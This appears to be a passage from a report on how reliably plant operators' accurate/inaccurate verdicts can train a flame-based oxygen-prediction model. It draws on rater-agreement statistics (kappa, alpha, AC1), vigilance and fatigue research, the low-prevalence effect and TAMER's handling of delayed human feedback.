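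These results are good, but they cover only readings that were too high, because EPA wanted to know how often an observer might wrongly accuse a plant. A set of readings that came out 20 points too low would apparently still count as a success. Low readings are a known problem because smoke is harder to see against a background of similar colour and brightness. White smoke can seem to disappear against a white sky, so the observer may badly underestimate its opacity. EPA accepts this because the error favours the plant. But neither kind of error is safe for a model that learns from verdicts, since it can learn from a reading that is too low as easily as from one that is too high.

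Averaging explains much of the difference between Method 9 and a single verdict. Suppose an observer's readings scatter around the true opacity with a typical error of 7 points, and the errors are independent. The average of 24 readings would then have a typical error of 7 / √24, or about 1.4 points. Real readings of the same plume are not fully independent, and averaging doesn't correct for a poor background that lowers all 24, but it removes most of the random error that remains in a single verdict.

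Furnace operators also have a harder job than smoke readers because oxygen is invisible, and they have to infer it from a flame that responds to temperature and fuel as well. Smoke readers can see opacity directly, since it is the degree to which smoke hides what is behind it. Method 9 results are therefore probably near the best to expect from people who judge combustion by eye, and they depend on training, regular tests, controlled viewing conditions and averaging many readings.

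### Grading a model that is more precise than the operator

The calculation below illustrates how precise an operator's own estimate needs to be, using assumed numbers borrowed from the furnace study. In that study, the root mean squared error was 1.57 for the "traditional method", 1.12 for the model before feedback, and 0.60 for the model after feedback.

Suppose the operator estimates the oxygen level as accurately as the traditional method, with a typical error of 1.57. Suppose also that all errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, that the operator's errors are independent of the model's, and that the tolerance is 1 point. The operator approves a prediction when it is within 1 point of their own estimate.

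If the model's error is x, the chance that the operator approves is

F((x + 1) / 1.57) − F((x − 1) / 1.57)

where F(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This comes to 48 percent for a prediction that is exactly right, 40 percent for one that is off by 1 point and 23 percent for one that is off by 2. The operator rejects the perfect prediction slightly more often than not, and barely distinguishes it from one at the edge of the tolerance.

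Averaging over all the model's errors gives the operator's TPR, FPR and J. The last two rows show a hypothetical operator with a typical error of only 0.50.

| Operator's typical error | Model's typical error | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1.57 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

With the initial model, about 628 of every 1,000 predictions are accurate. The less precise operator approves 284 of those and 112 of the 372 inaccurate ones, so more than half of the predictions this operator rejects are accurate. Once the model's error has dropped to 0.60, about 904 of every 1,000 predictions are accurate, but the operator rejects 491 of the accurate ones, and fewer than half of all the operator's verdicts are correct.

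J falls as the model improves because most of its inaccurate predictions then lie just outside the tolerance and look much like the accurate ones just inside it.

A more lenient operator would do only slightly better. If the operator approved every prediction within about 1.8 points of the private estimate, J would rise from 0.15 to 0.19 with the initial model, which is roughly the best any such cut-off can achieve. An operator who estimates the oxygen level less precisely than the model can barely judge its predictions, so only a better estimate makes a large difference, as the last two rows show.

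Some of the assumptions may underestimate operators. "The traditional method" may not refer to operators' own estimates, and a skilled operator may be much more precise than 1.57. Operators on watch also know things that a single image does not show, such as a recent change of fuel or how the flame looked ten minutes ago. This might help them recognise an implausible prediction even without a good estimate of their own.

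Assuming independent errors probably overstates how well operators can judge predictions. The operator and the model both use images of the same flame, so dust on the camera could make both guess too low, and the operator would then be likely to approve the model's mistake. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, J for the initial model would drop from 0.15 to about 0.03, and the verdicts would carry almost no information.

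Large errors are easier to detect. Under the original assumptions, the operator would reject 90 percent of predictions off by 3 points and more than 99 percent of those off by 5. Verdicts could therefore be useful for a new model that still makes large errors, or for catching a sudden failure such as a blocked camera. They are least informative for a model that is usually within a point of the true value.

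## How far do operators disagree, and what does their agreement prove?

Experts who judge images often disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves. In one study, eight pathologists were unanimous on only about half of a set of suspicious skin lesions. In another, engine inspectors contradicted their own verdicts on about one blade in six. No such figures exist for the furnace operators. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the operators right, since those who learned from the same reference photographs can make the same mistakes.

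### Why two operators give different verdicts

Suppose the model predicts 6.4 percent oxygen, and one operator presses "accurate" while another presses "inaccurate". They may have read the flame differently, one putting the oxygen at 6 percent and the other at 5. They may agree that it is 6 percent but tolerate different amounts of error. Both may be unsure, with one approving when in doubt and the other rejecting. Or one may have pressed the wrong button. The same operator may also judge differently from one week to the next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such changes "annotator drift" and lists them among the common sources of error in preference data.

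These causes need different remedies. A written tolerance would define how close a prediction must be, but it wouldn't help when two operators see different oxygen levels in the same flame. Showing an operator the same case twice exposes slips and changes of mind, but not a private tolerance, because someone who always accepts errors of up to 2 points can be consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in chatbot training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, so they judge different things even though each answers consistently.

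People can differ widely in how readily they approve. *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022) reports a test in which 50 people who work in engine maintenance judged photographs of 26 engine blades, 8 of them defective. Each person saw every photograph twice, in random order. One inspector rejected all 8 defective blades and 12 of the 18 sound ones both times. Another passed 7 of the 8 defective blades both times and rejected no sound blade twice. The two gave opposite verdicts on at least 18 of the 26 blades, although each was highly consistent.

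### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two people give the same verdict. Suppose two operators independently judge the same 100 predictions:

| | B says "accurate" | B says "inaccurate" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says "accurate" | 82 | 7 | 89 |
| A says "inaccurate" | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

They agree on 86 predictions, so raw agreement is 0.86. That sounds high, but each of them approves 89 predictions out of 100. Two people who approved 89 percent at random, without looking at the flame, would both approve about 79 and both reject about 1, and so would agree on about 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

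κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each operator approves. Here Pₑ = 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.804, and κ = (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.285. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha is built from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.14. The disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from all 200, Dₑ, is 0.197. Alpha is therefore about 0.29, almost the same as kappa, but it is more flexible. Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement* that alpha works with any number of people and with missing answers, which suits a plant where few predictions would get a verdict from every operator. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. If operators wrote down oxygen levels instead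 of pressing buttons, 6.0 against 6.2 could count as a smaller disagreement than 6.0 against 9.0.

Researchers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

### The dispute over kappa

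Kappa depends heavily on how often operators approve. If the two operators had both approved 43 predictions, both rejected 43 and disagreed on the same 14, raw agreement would still be 0.86, but kappa would be 0.72.

This creates a problem for any plant that tracks agreement while its model improves. If two operators have the same Youden's J and make their errors independently,

κ = J² × π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))

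where π is the share of predictions that are accurate and q is the share each operator approves. Take two operators with the TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.30 from the earlier example. When 80 percent of predictions are accurate, their raw agreement is 0.77 and their kappa 0.34. When 95 percent are accurate, raw agreement rises to 0.81 and kappa falls to 0.15. The operators have not changed at all.

The effect appears in *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for use during breast cancer surgery. Two pathologists made 146 paired evaluations and agreed on whether a tumour was present 97.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.942. They agreed more often, 98.6 percent of the time, on whether the specimen was suitable for examination, but kappa was only 0.651, presumably because nearly all the specimens were suitable.

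Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compared agreement measures on a million two-by-two tables, calls kappa a poor estimator of agreement. Kilem Gwet objects that the chance correction treats every rating as though people had assigned it at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) presents both this objection and a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who say high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. In their view, a low kappa correctly reflects how little chance the cases gave people to show they can tell good from bad.

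Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.83 for the table of 100 predictions. PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half and gives 0.72. But Menzner and Leidner point out that both measures can be well above zero even when people answer independently. Two operators who each approved 89 percent of predictions without looking would have an expected kappa of 0 and an expected AC1 of about 0.76. AC1 is therefore poor at detecting careless approval, which is one of the main things a plant would want to detect.

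Two papers interpret similar agreement rates in opposite ways. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each approved 95 percent of the items and agreed on 90.4 percent, but kappa was −0.011. The researchers attribute the low kappa to the skewed ratings and also report an AC1 of 0.894, though they don't claim high agreement beyond chance. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail when they make commercial recommendations. The classifications matched in 95.1 percent of cases, but chance would give 93.0 percent, and the paper calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 the more honest figure.

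Kappa is the safer guide to operators' verdicts. The rates in *BanTMedQA* imply that both raters rejected the same item about 2 times in 1,000, roughly what chance would produce. This doesn't show that the raters were careless, since there may have been very few bad items to find, but it is also no evidence that they could find bad items reliably. The same would apply to operators judging a flame model that is usually right.

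According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa can be low either because one outcome really is very common or because one person favours one answer. An accurate model and an operator who approves out of habit can therefore produce similar values, and only a reference measurement can distinguish the two cases. Publishing all four cells of the table helps more than publishing any single coefficient. Menzner and Leidner also recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, so that nobody picks the most flattering one.

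### How often experts agree in comparable tasks

The closest parallel to estimating oxygen from a flame is probably pathologists estimating a percentage by eye. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists examined 199 lung cancer samples and estimated the share of tumour cells that carry PD-L1, a protein doctors test for when choosing a treatment. Their estimates differed by 8 percentage points on average. Doctors sort these percentages into categories with boundaries at 1 and 50 percent, and any two pathologists chose the same category 75 percent of the time. All three did so for 62 percent of samples, and kappa was 0.61. A tolerance, like one of these boundaries, can turn a small difference between two estimates into opposite verdicts.

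Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, had eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience diagnose 792 skin lesions from digital slides. All eight agreed on 53.5 percent of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9 percent. Kappa was 0.70 overall but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, an early form that has not grown into deeper skin. One pathologist gave that diagnosis to 4.7 percent of the lesions and another to 18.6 percent. Since they were looking at the same slides, a difference that large suggests that the pathologists used different thresholds for the diagnosis.

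In the blade study, all 50 inspectors agreed on only 4 of the 26 blades (15.4 percent). The size of the panel partly explains this low rate, because a single slip by any inspector was enough to break unanimity. When the researchers repeated the calculation with two inspectors, all four of their verdicts matched on 65 percent of blades. With five inspectors, the rate fell to 31 percent. Unanimity rates are therefore comparable only between panels of the same size.

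How consistently people judge the same case limits how well they can agree with others. On average, the blade inspectors gave the same verdict both times on 82.5 percent of blades. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies six months after diagnosing them. They repeated their diagnosis for 92 percent of invasive cancers but only 53 percent of benign samples with abnormal cells, so consistency evidently depends on how clear the case is.

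Judgements used to train chatbots can be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the exercise three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent), when guessing would give about half. When they had first found one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences. The sample is small, but it suggests that a person's weak preference is a poor guide to what they will choose a few days later.

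Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two sets of human ratings of chatbot output. The majority's verdict on whether something was harmful then flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters who only made random errors should have moved the averages much less, so the inconsistent raters seem to have leaned in a particular direction.

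### Agreement is not accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement between two operators does reveal how often they are wrong. Suppose each errs with probability e, equally often on accurate and inaccurate predictions, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.86

This gives an error rate of e = 7.6 percent for each operator. The equation has a second solution, 92.4 percent, because two people who are nearly always wrong agree as often as two who are nearly always right.

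Without those assumptions, the table of 100 predictions could come from very different pairs of operators:

| Assumption about the operators | Accurate predictions | TPR | FPR | J | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally likely on accurate and inaccurate predictions | 96% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 7.6% |
| Independent errors, but both operators are lenient | 80% | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 13% |
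| Shared errors | 70% | 0.87 | 0.93 | −0.06 | 37% |

In each of the three pairs, both operators approve 82 predictions, both reject 4, and they disagree on 14. Raw agreement and kappa are therefore identical across the pairs, yet one pair's feedback would be excellent for training the model and another's would slightly mislead it. In the example with shared errors, 26 of the 82 predictions that both operators approve are inaccurate. This could happen if both had learned to read flames from the same misleading photograph, or if dust on the camera made the flame look dull to both.

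Disagreement between operators is more informative about error than agreement is. Once the plant has set a tolerance, one of the two operators must be wrong each time they disagree, so disagreeing on 14 predictions in 100 means an average error rate of at least 7 percent. Their agreement on the other 86 sets no useful upper limit on that rate, because both can be wrong together.

Giving the same verdict twice doesn't prove an operator right either. The average blade inspector gave the same verdict twice on 21.5 of the 26 blades but was right on only 17.6 of those, so nearly a fifth of the consistent verdicts were wrong. Aust and Pons (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies*, tested an image-processing program that gave identical answers every time it was given the same blades but was right only 48.8 percent of the time.

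Agreement is still some evidence that people are right if their errors differ. In the blade study's calculation for two inspectors, the pair agreed on 17 of the 26 blades and were right about 15 of those, a much better rate than the average inspector achieved over all 26. All 50 inspectors agreed on four blades and were right about each one. But those were probably the easiest blades, and the researchers could check the inspectors' answers only because they knew which blades were defective.

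Haggenmüller and colleagues had no such independent answer. They took the panel's majority vote as the truth and let the most experienced pathologist decide when there was no majority. In 11 cases, all eight panel members contradicted the hospital's original diagnosis. The panel may well have been right, but it worked without the additional stains that at least one of the hospitals used routinely. Experts who all lack the same piece of evidence can agree on a wrong conclusion, and furnace operators always lack one because they cannot see oxygen.

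### Noise or information?

Disagreement may be noise that averaging removes, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, supports this view for large groups. The researchers repeatedly split their ratings at random into halves and compared the preferences each half produced. Reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But individuals can disagree a good deal even when the average is stable, and a stable average can still be wrong if everyone shares a bias.

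*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues instead that disagreement is informative because it can reflect ambiguity or differences in values, which training on pooled judgements may hide from the model. Values matter less for flames than for chatbots. Metz and colleagues note that there may be no true reward when people judge something by taste. A furnace, however, has a true oxygen level, so an operator who thinks it is 4 percent when it is 6 percent is mistaken rather than expressing a minority opinion.

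In the melanoma study, disagreement marked the cases that were hard to read. The panel failed to reach a majority on 33 percent of invasive melanomas up to 1 millimetre thick, but on fewer than 3.5 percent of those in any thicker group. Doctors' own doubts were also informative, as the panel disagreed with 10 of the 14 diagnoses that skin specialists had made with the lowest confidence, but with only 25 of the 136 made with the highest. When operators split on a frame, it may likewise be because nobody could tell the oxygen level from the flame, or because the prediction was close to the edge of the tolerance.

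A plant could find out which kind of disagreement it has by showing the same operators the same predictions again, without telling them that they are repeats. If the verdicts change haphazardly, the disagreement is mostly noise and averaging will help. If the operators repeat their original verdicts, they probably have different tolerances or read flames differently, and averaging would only produce a compromise. If operators keep disagreeing on the same kinds of frame, those frames are probably ambiguous.

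Pan and colleagues did not report how widely their panel's ratings varied, and an average alone doesn't show whether the panel agreed. On the panel's 0-to-2 scale, a flame could average 1 because everybody found it uncertain, or because half the panel confidently called it stable and the other half confidently called it unstable.

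## How do fatigue, pace and long watches change the verdicts?

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes, and control-room operators do worse on attention tests after a twelve-hour shift than before it. Operators may also miss more of a model's errors as it improves, because the errors become rarer and people often overlook rare errors. None of the studies below involved flame monitoring, so the size of these effects on furnace operators' verdicts is unknown.

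### Sensitivity and criterion

A tired operator may find it harder to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but approve more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two changes.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe such a decision as a point on a scale of evidence. For a flame operator, the evidence is how well the predicted oxygen level seems to fit the flame. Accurate predictions seem to fit better on average, but both kinds vary, so their bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point above which the operator approves. If the curves have equal widths, both can be calculated from the operator's TPR and FPR:

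d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. A negative c means the operator leans toward approving.

For the operator in the earlier example, z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.30) = −0.524, so d′ is 1.81 and c is −0.38. The table compares this operator with two hypothetical versions of the same person later in the shift:

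| | d′ | c | TPR | FPR | J | Average reward, accurate predictions | Average reward, inaccurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 1.81 | −0.38 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| More lenient | 1.81 | −1.00 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.43 | +0.94 | +0.08 |
| Less sensitive | 1.22 | −0.38 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 | +0.68 | −0.18 |

J falls by the same amount in both cases, so it cannot show which change has happened, but the remedies differ. A plant can ask a lenient operator to be stricter, for instance by explaining the consequences of a missed error. An operator who no longer sees the difference needs a rest or a clearer image, and instructions won't help.

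Vigilance researchers usually define the terms the other way round. Their "signal" is the rare event that people should catch, which here is an inaccurate prediction. A "hit" is then rejecting an inaccurate prediction, and a "false alarm" is rejecting an accurate one. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. When these researchers write that people became more "conservative", they mean more reluctant to report a signal, so an operator who became more conservative would approve more predictions.

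### The vigilance decrement

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of long watches in 1948. In his best-known test, people watched a clock-like hand that moved in steps and reported the rare occasions when it took a double step. They caught fewer of these as the watch went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour, according to a review by Klein and Feltmate (2025), *The vigilance decrement*. A half-hour break or a telephone call reduced or removed the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, 30-second interruptions every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

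Psychologists have disagreed since the early 1960s about whether people on watch lose sensitivity or change their criterion. Broadbent and Gregory found that only the criterion shifted. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and found that sensitivity fell. In the late 1970s Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. In his analysis, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard they remembered.

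A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that the loss of sensitivity was more widespread. The average effect size across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies was 0.71, measured as the fall in sensitivity between the first and last parts of a watch relative to its variability. Pace still mattered when people judged a physical quality such as brightness against a remembered standard, with the predicted effect growing from almost zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. An operator who judges flames from memory does something similar and might benefit from fewer requests per minute. A slower pace brought no such benefit when people had everything they needed to compare in view, as an operator with reference photographs does.

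Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is a statistical artefact. In many vigilance tests, people make almost no false alarms. If they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall, but their false alarms are already near zero and can't fall much further. The formula then gives a lower sensitivity even though sensitivity hasn't changed. To avoid this, the researchers had people watch for words that named four-legged animals and included tempting wrong answers, such as animals without four legs. When they analysed just the responses to targets and tempting wrong answers, only the criterion had shifted.

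Lapses of attention can produce a similar illusion. Suppose the operator in the table starts approving one prediction in five without looking but judges the rest as well as before. The TPR becomes 0.92 and the FPR 0.44. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.56 and a c of −0.63, as if the operator had become both less sensitive and more lenient. When researchers reanalysed a large set of vigilance data with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses, and the evidence of a fall in sensitivity disappeared.

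Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but that there are no grounds for dismissing them all. Operators approve a larger share of inaccurate predictions whether they become less sensitive or more lenient, so a plant can protect its data without settling the dispute. To choose a remedy, it would also need to track how often operators reject accurate predictions, because that rate rises if sensitivity falls and drops if they become more lenient.

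In most of these laboratory experiments, people respond only when they notice something rare, but a furnace operator who must press a button for every prediction has to keep responding. This might keep the operator engaged, or it might turn approval into a habit. Inspectors who use EPA's Method 9 avoid part of the problem because they only glance at the smoke every 15 seconds.

### Night shifts and alarm load

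Kazemi, Haidarimoghadam and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness*, tested 60 control-room operators at a petrochemical complex in southern Iran. The operators worked seven twelve-hour nights and then seven twelve-hour days, followed by a week off. In one test they watched 150 digits flash on a screen and pressed a key whenever they saw a 4. In another they pressed a key whenever two digits in a row matched.

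| Measure | Night shift, before | Night shift, after | Day shift, before | Day shift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses for a wrong digit | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Missed 4s | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Memory score | 104.8 | 94.6 | 106.1 | 102.0 |
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | 1.67 | 5.05 | 3.07 | 2.09 |

Wrong key presses more than doubled over both shifts, while the small rise in missed digits could have been chance. The operators' errors were mostly wrong presses, whereas people in Mackworth's task miss signals. Haste does not explain the wrong presses, because reaction times also got longer over both shifts. But the digit test takes less than two minutes, and the operators took it in a quiet room away from their consoles. It measures their state at the end of a shift and is weak evidence of how well they had watched the process during it.

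*Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* reports a similar pattern among operators who direct ship traffic. Their fatigue, sleepiness and workload increased during every shift, and by far the most at night. The night shift was three hours longer than the others, so darkness may not have been the only reason for the larger increase.

Operators also have to fit verdicts around their other work. Two experiments at Louisiana State University, described in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, tested how people handle alarms on a pipeline simulator. In one, students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. Uhack's 2010 thesis on this experiment, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, reports that their accuracy also varied with the alarm rate and the type of display.

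The second experiment in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 professional operators for an hour at a time. They took 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At that speed, 30 alarms take about 13 minutes, so a queue built up. Response time differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

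Real consoles usually have far fewer alarms. A survey of 37 consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, and according to an industry guideline, five are probably too many. Both experiments suggest this guideline is cautious, but their participants had nothing else to do. If a flame monitor required a verdict every minute, operators would have ten extra tasks per ten minutes, more than four times the average number of alarms. Giving a verdict should take less time than handling an alarm, but judging a flame properly may not be quick.

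When alarms piled up, the professionals kept up with the important ones by spending less time on the rest. Operators would probably rush their verdicts in the same way, so their most careless answers would come during a disturbance, when the flame looks least familiar and the model is most likely to be wrong.

### Fatigue among people who label data

Direct evidence on tired RLHF annotators is scarce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress and strain could shift annotators' preferences, but present this as a hypothesis to test. They note that the available datasets usually don't record time on task, breaks or workload.

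Their calculation shows why a large dataset would not solve the problem. If a fraction f of verdicts come from people in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of a given answer by δ, the average changes by f × δ however many verdicts there are. Suppose one-fifth of a plant's verdicts come from the last hours of night shifts, when operators are 15 percentage points more likely to approve an inaccurate prediction. The overall false positive rate would rise by 3 percentage points, and collecting more verdicts on the same schedule would not reduce it.

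*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is a rare attempt to measure the effect of long sessions directly. The researchers tracked annotation time and loss of quality as 15 professional annotators compared chatbot answers. But only five annotators used each of the three labelling methods, so one unusually tired or careful person could noticeably change a group's result.

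Comparing options can tire people quickly. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, participants made about 41 pairwise comparisons of robot settings before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and they reported severe fatigue. Pressing one of two buttons is less work, but an operator would have to do it for a whole shift.

The most detailed record of a long labelling job is *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa does not depend on how common each label is, so the decline cannot be the effect that lowers Cohen's kappa when nearly all cases get the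 same label.

Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. The biggest increase in speed came before agreement dropped, so speed did not explain the decline. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that exams and deadlines led the students to spread out their work in later batches. Students who worked at the same time may also have talked to each other, which would raise agreement without making the labels better.

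Long runs of approvals are a poor sign that an operator has stopped checking the flame predictions, because an accurate model also leads to long runs. An operator who approves 80 percent of predictions will give five approvals in a row on average, and one who approves 95 percent will give 20. A plant could detect unchecked approvals only by seeing whether the runs continue through predictions that the sensor shows to be wrong.

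### When errors become rare

When Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, the searchers missed 7 percent of targets if half the images contained one, but 30 percent if only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible, so experience does not prevent it. For flame operators, the rare target is an inaccurate prediction, which becomes rarer as the model improves.

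*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (effect size 1.80), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

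This reluctance can be a sensible response. If π is the share of predictions that are accurate, an operator who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − π) / π] / d′

With a d′ of 1.81 and 95 percent of predictions accurate, c is −1.63, and the operator approves 99 percent of accurate predictions and 77 percent of inaccurate ones. Moving the criterion from its original −0.38 to −1.63 raises the share of correct verdicts from 89 percent to nearly 96 percent but lowers J from 0.60 to 0.23. Of the 50 inaccurate predictions in every 1,000, the operator approves 38 instead of 15. A plant that praised operators for being right as often as possible would encourage this shift, although the model learns less from verdicts with a low J.

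Furnace operators might not shift in this direction, because the effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people who looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells showed no clear shift. In some sorting tasks they shifted the other way and counted more borderline cases as targets when real ones became rare. Flame operators seldom find out whether a verdict was right unless they can see the sensor. As the model improves, some might therefore start rejecting small errors that they used to accept.

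Inattention may also explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They concluded that people missed rare targets mainly because their minds wandered. If the same is true of operators, asking them to be stricter would do little good.

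### Late verdicts

Even a correct verdict can mislead the model if the software attaches it to the wrong prediction. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names both timing and correctness as key influences on the quality of feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. In that time, a camera recording 25 frames per second captures 5 to 20 new frames, and a flame can change noticeably.

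TAMER, Knox and Stone's method for training software agents with human feedback, deals with this delay by spreading each reward over recent moments. The agent learns to predict the reward a person would give for each action in each situation, and it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. When a person presses a button, TAMER estimates the probability that the press referred to each recent action, multiplies the reward by these probabilities, and updates its predictions.

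*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) gives the distribution of delays that Knox and Stone suggested, a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. Its density peaks at a delay of 0.28 seconds and has a long tail. If a flame monitor made a new prediction every half second and the operator pressed "accurate", the reward of +1 would be divided like this:

| When the prediction was on screen | Share of the reward |
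|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 seconds before the press | 0.53 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 seconds before | 0.34 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 seconds before | 0.10 |
| Earlier | 0.03 |

This works well for quick reactions, such as seeing a game character fall into a hole, but an operator who compares a flame with a reference picture may need several seconds. If the operator answered three seconds after seeing a prediction, TAMER would give nearly all of the reward to later predictions. *Deep TAMER* (2017) also tested spreading credit evenly over delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds. That would cover the slow verdict, but each half-second prediction in that window would get only about 13 percent of the reward, and predictions the operator never considered would get the same share.

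Spreading credit is useful when the agent cannot stop, as in a game. A flame monitor can hold one frame and its prediction on the screen until the operator answers, then store the verdict with that frame. The operator would not see the flame move unless the screen repeated a short clip.

### Feedback that depends on recent performance

People who train an agent also respond differently as it improves. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The workers rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). In the first two rounds, the dog's behaviour was bad, mediocre or good, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary.

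Whether people rewarded or punished the first step of that route depended on how their dog had behaved before. The average rating was 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been mediocre all along, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

An operator could likewise approve a prediction of 6.4 percent after a run of terrible estimates but reject it after a run of excellent ones. The risk is probably smaller than in the dog experiment, because whether a prediction is accurate is a factual question, while the workers in that experiment were free to encourage progress. The risk would be greater in a plant with no written tolerance.

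Feedback also becomes less frequent over time. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), a study of TAMER with 561 museum visitors, cites earlier experiments in which people gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. Trainers may get tired or see no need to keep praising an agent that already behaves well. In one of those experiments, the researchers deliberately made the agent perform worse whenever feedback slowed. People responded with more feedback, but the agent's performance suffered.

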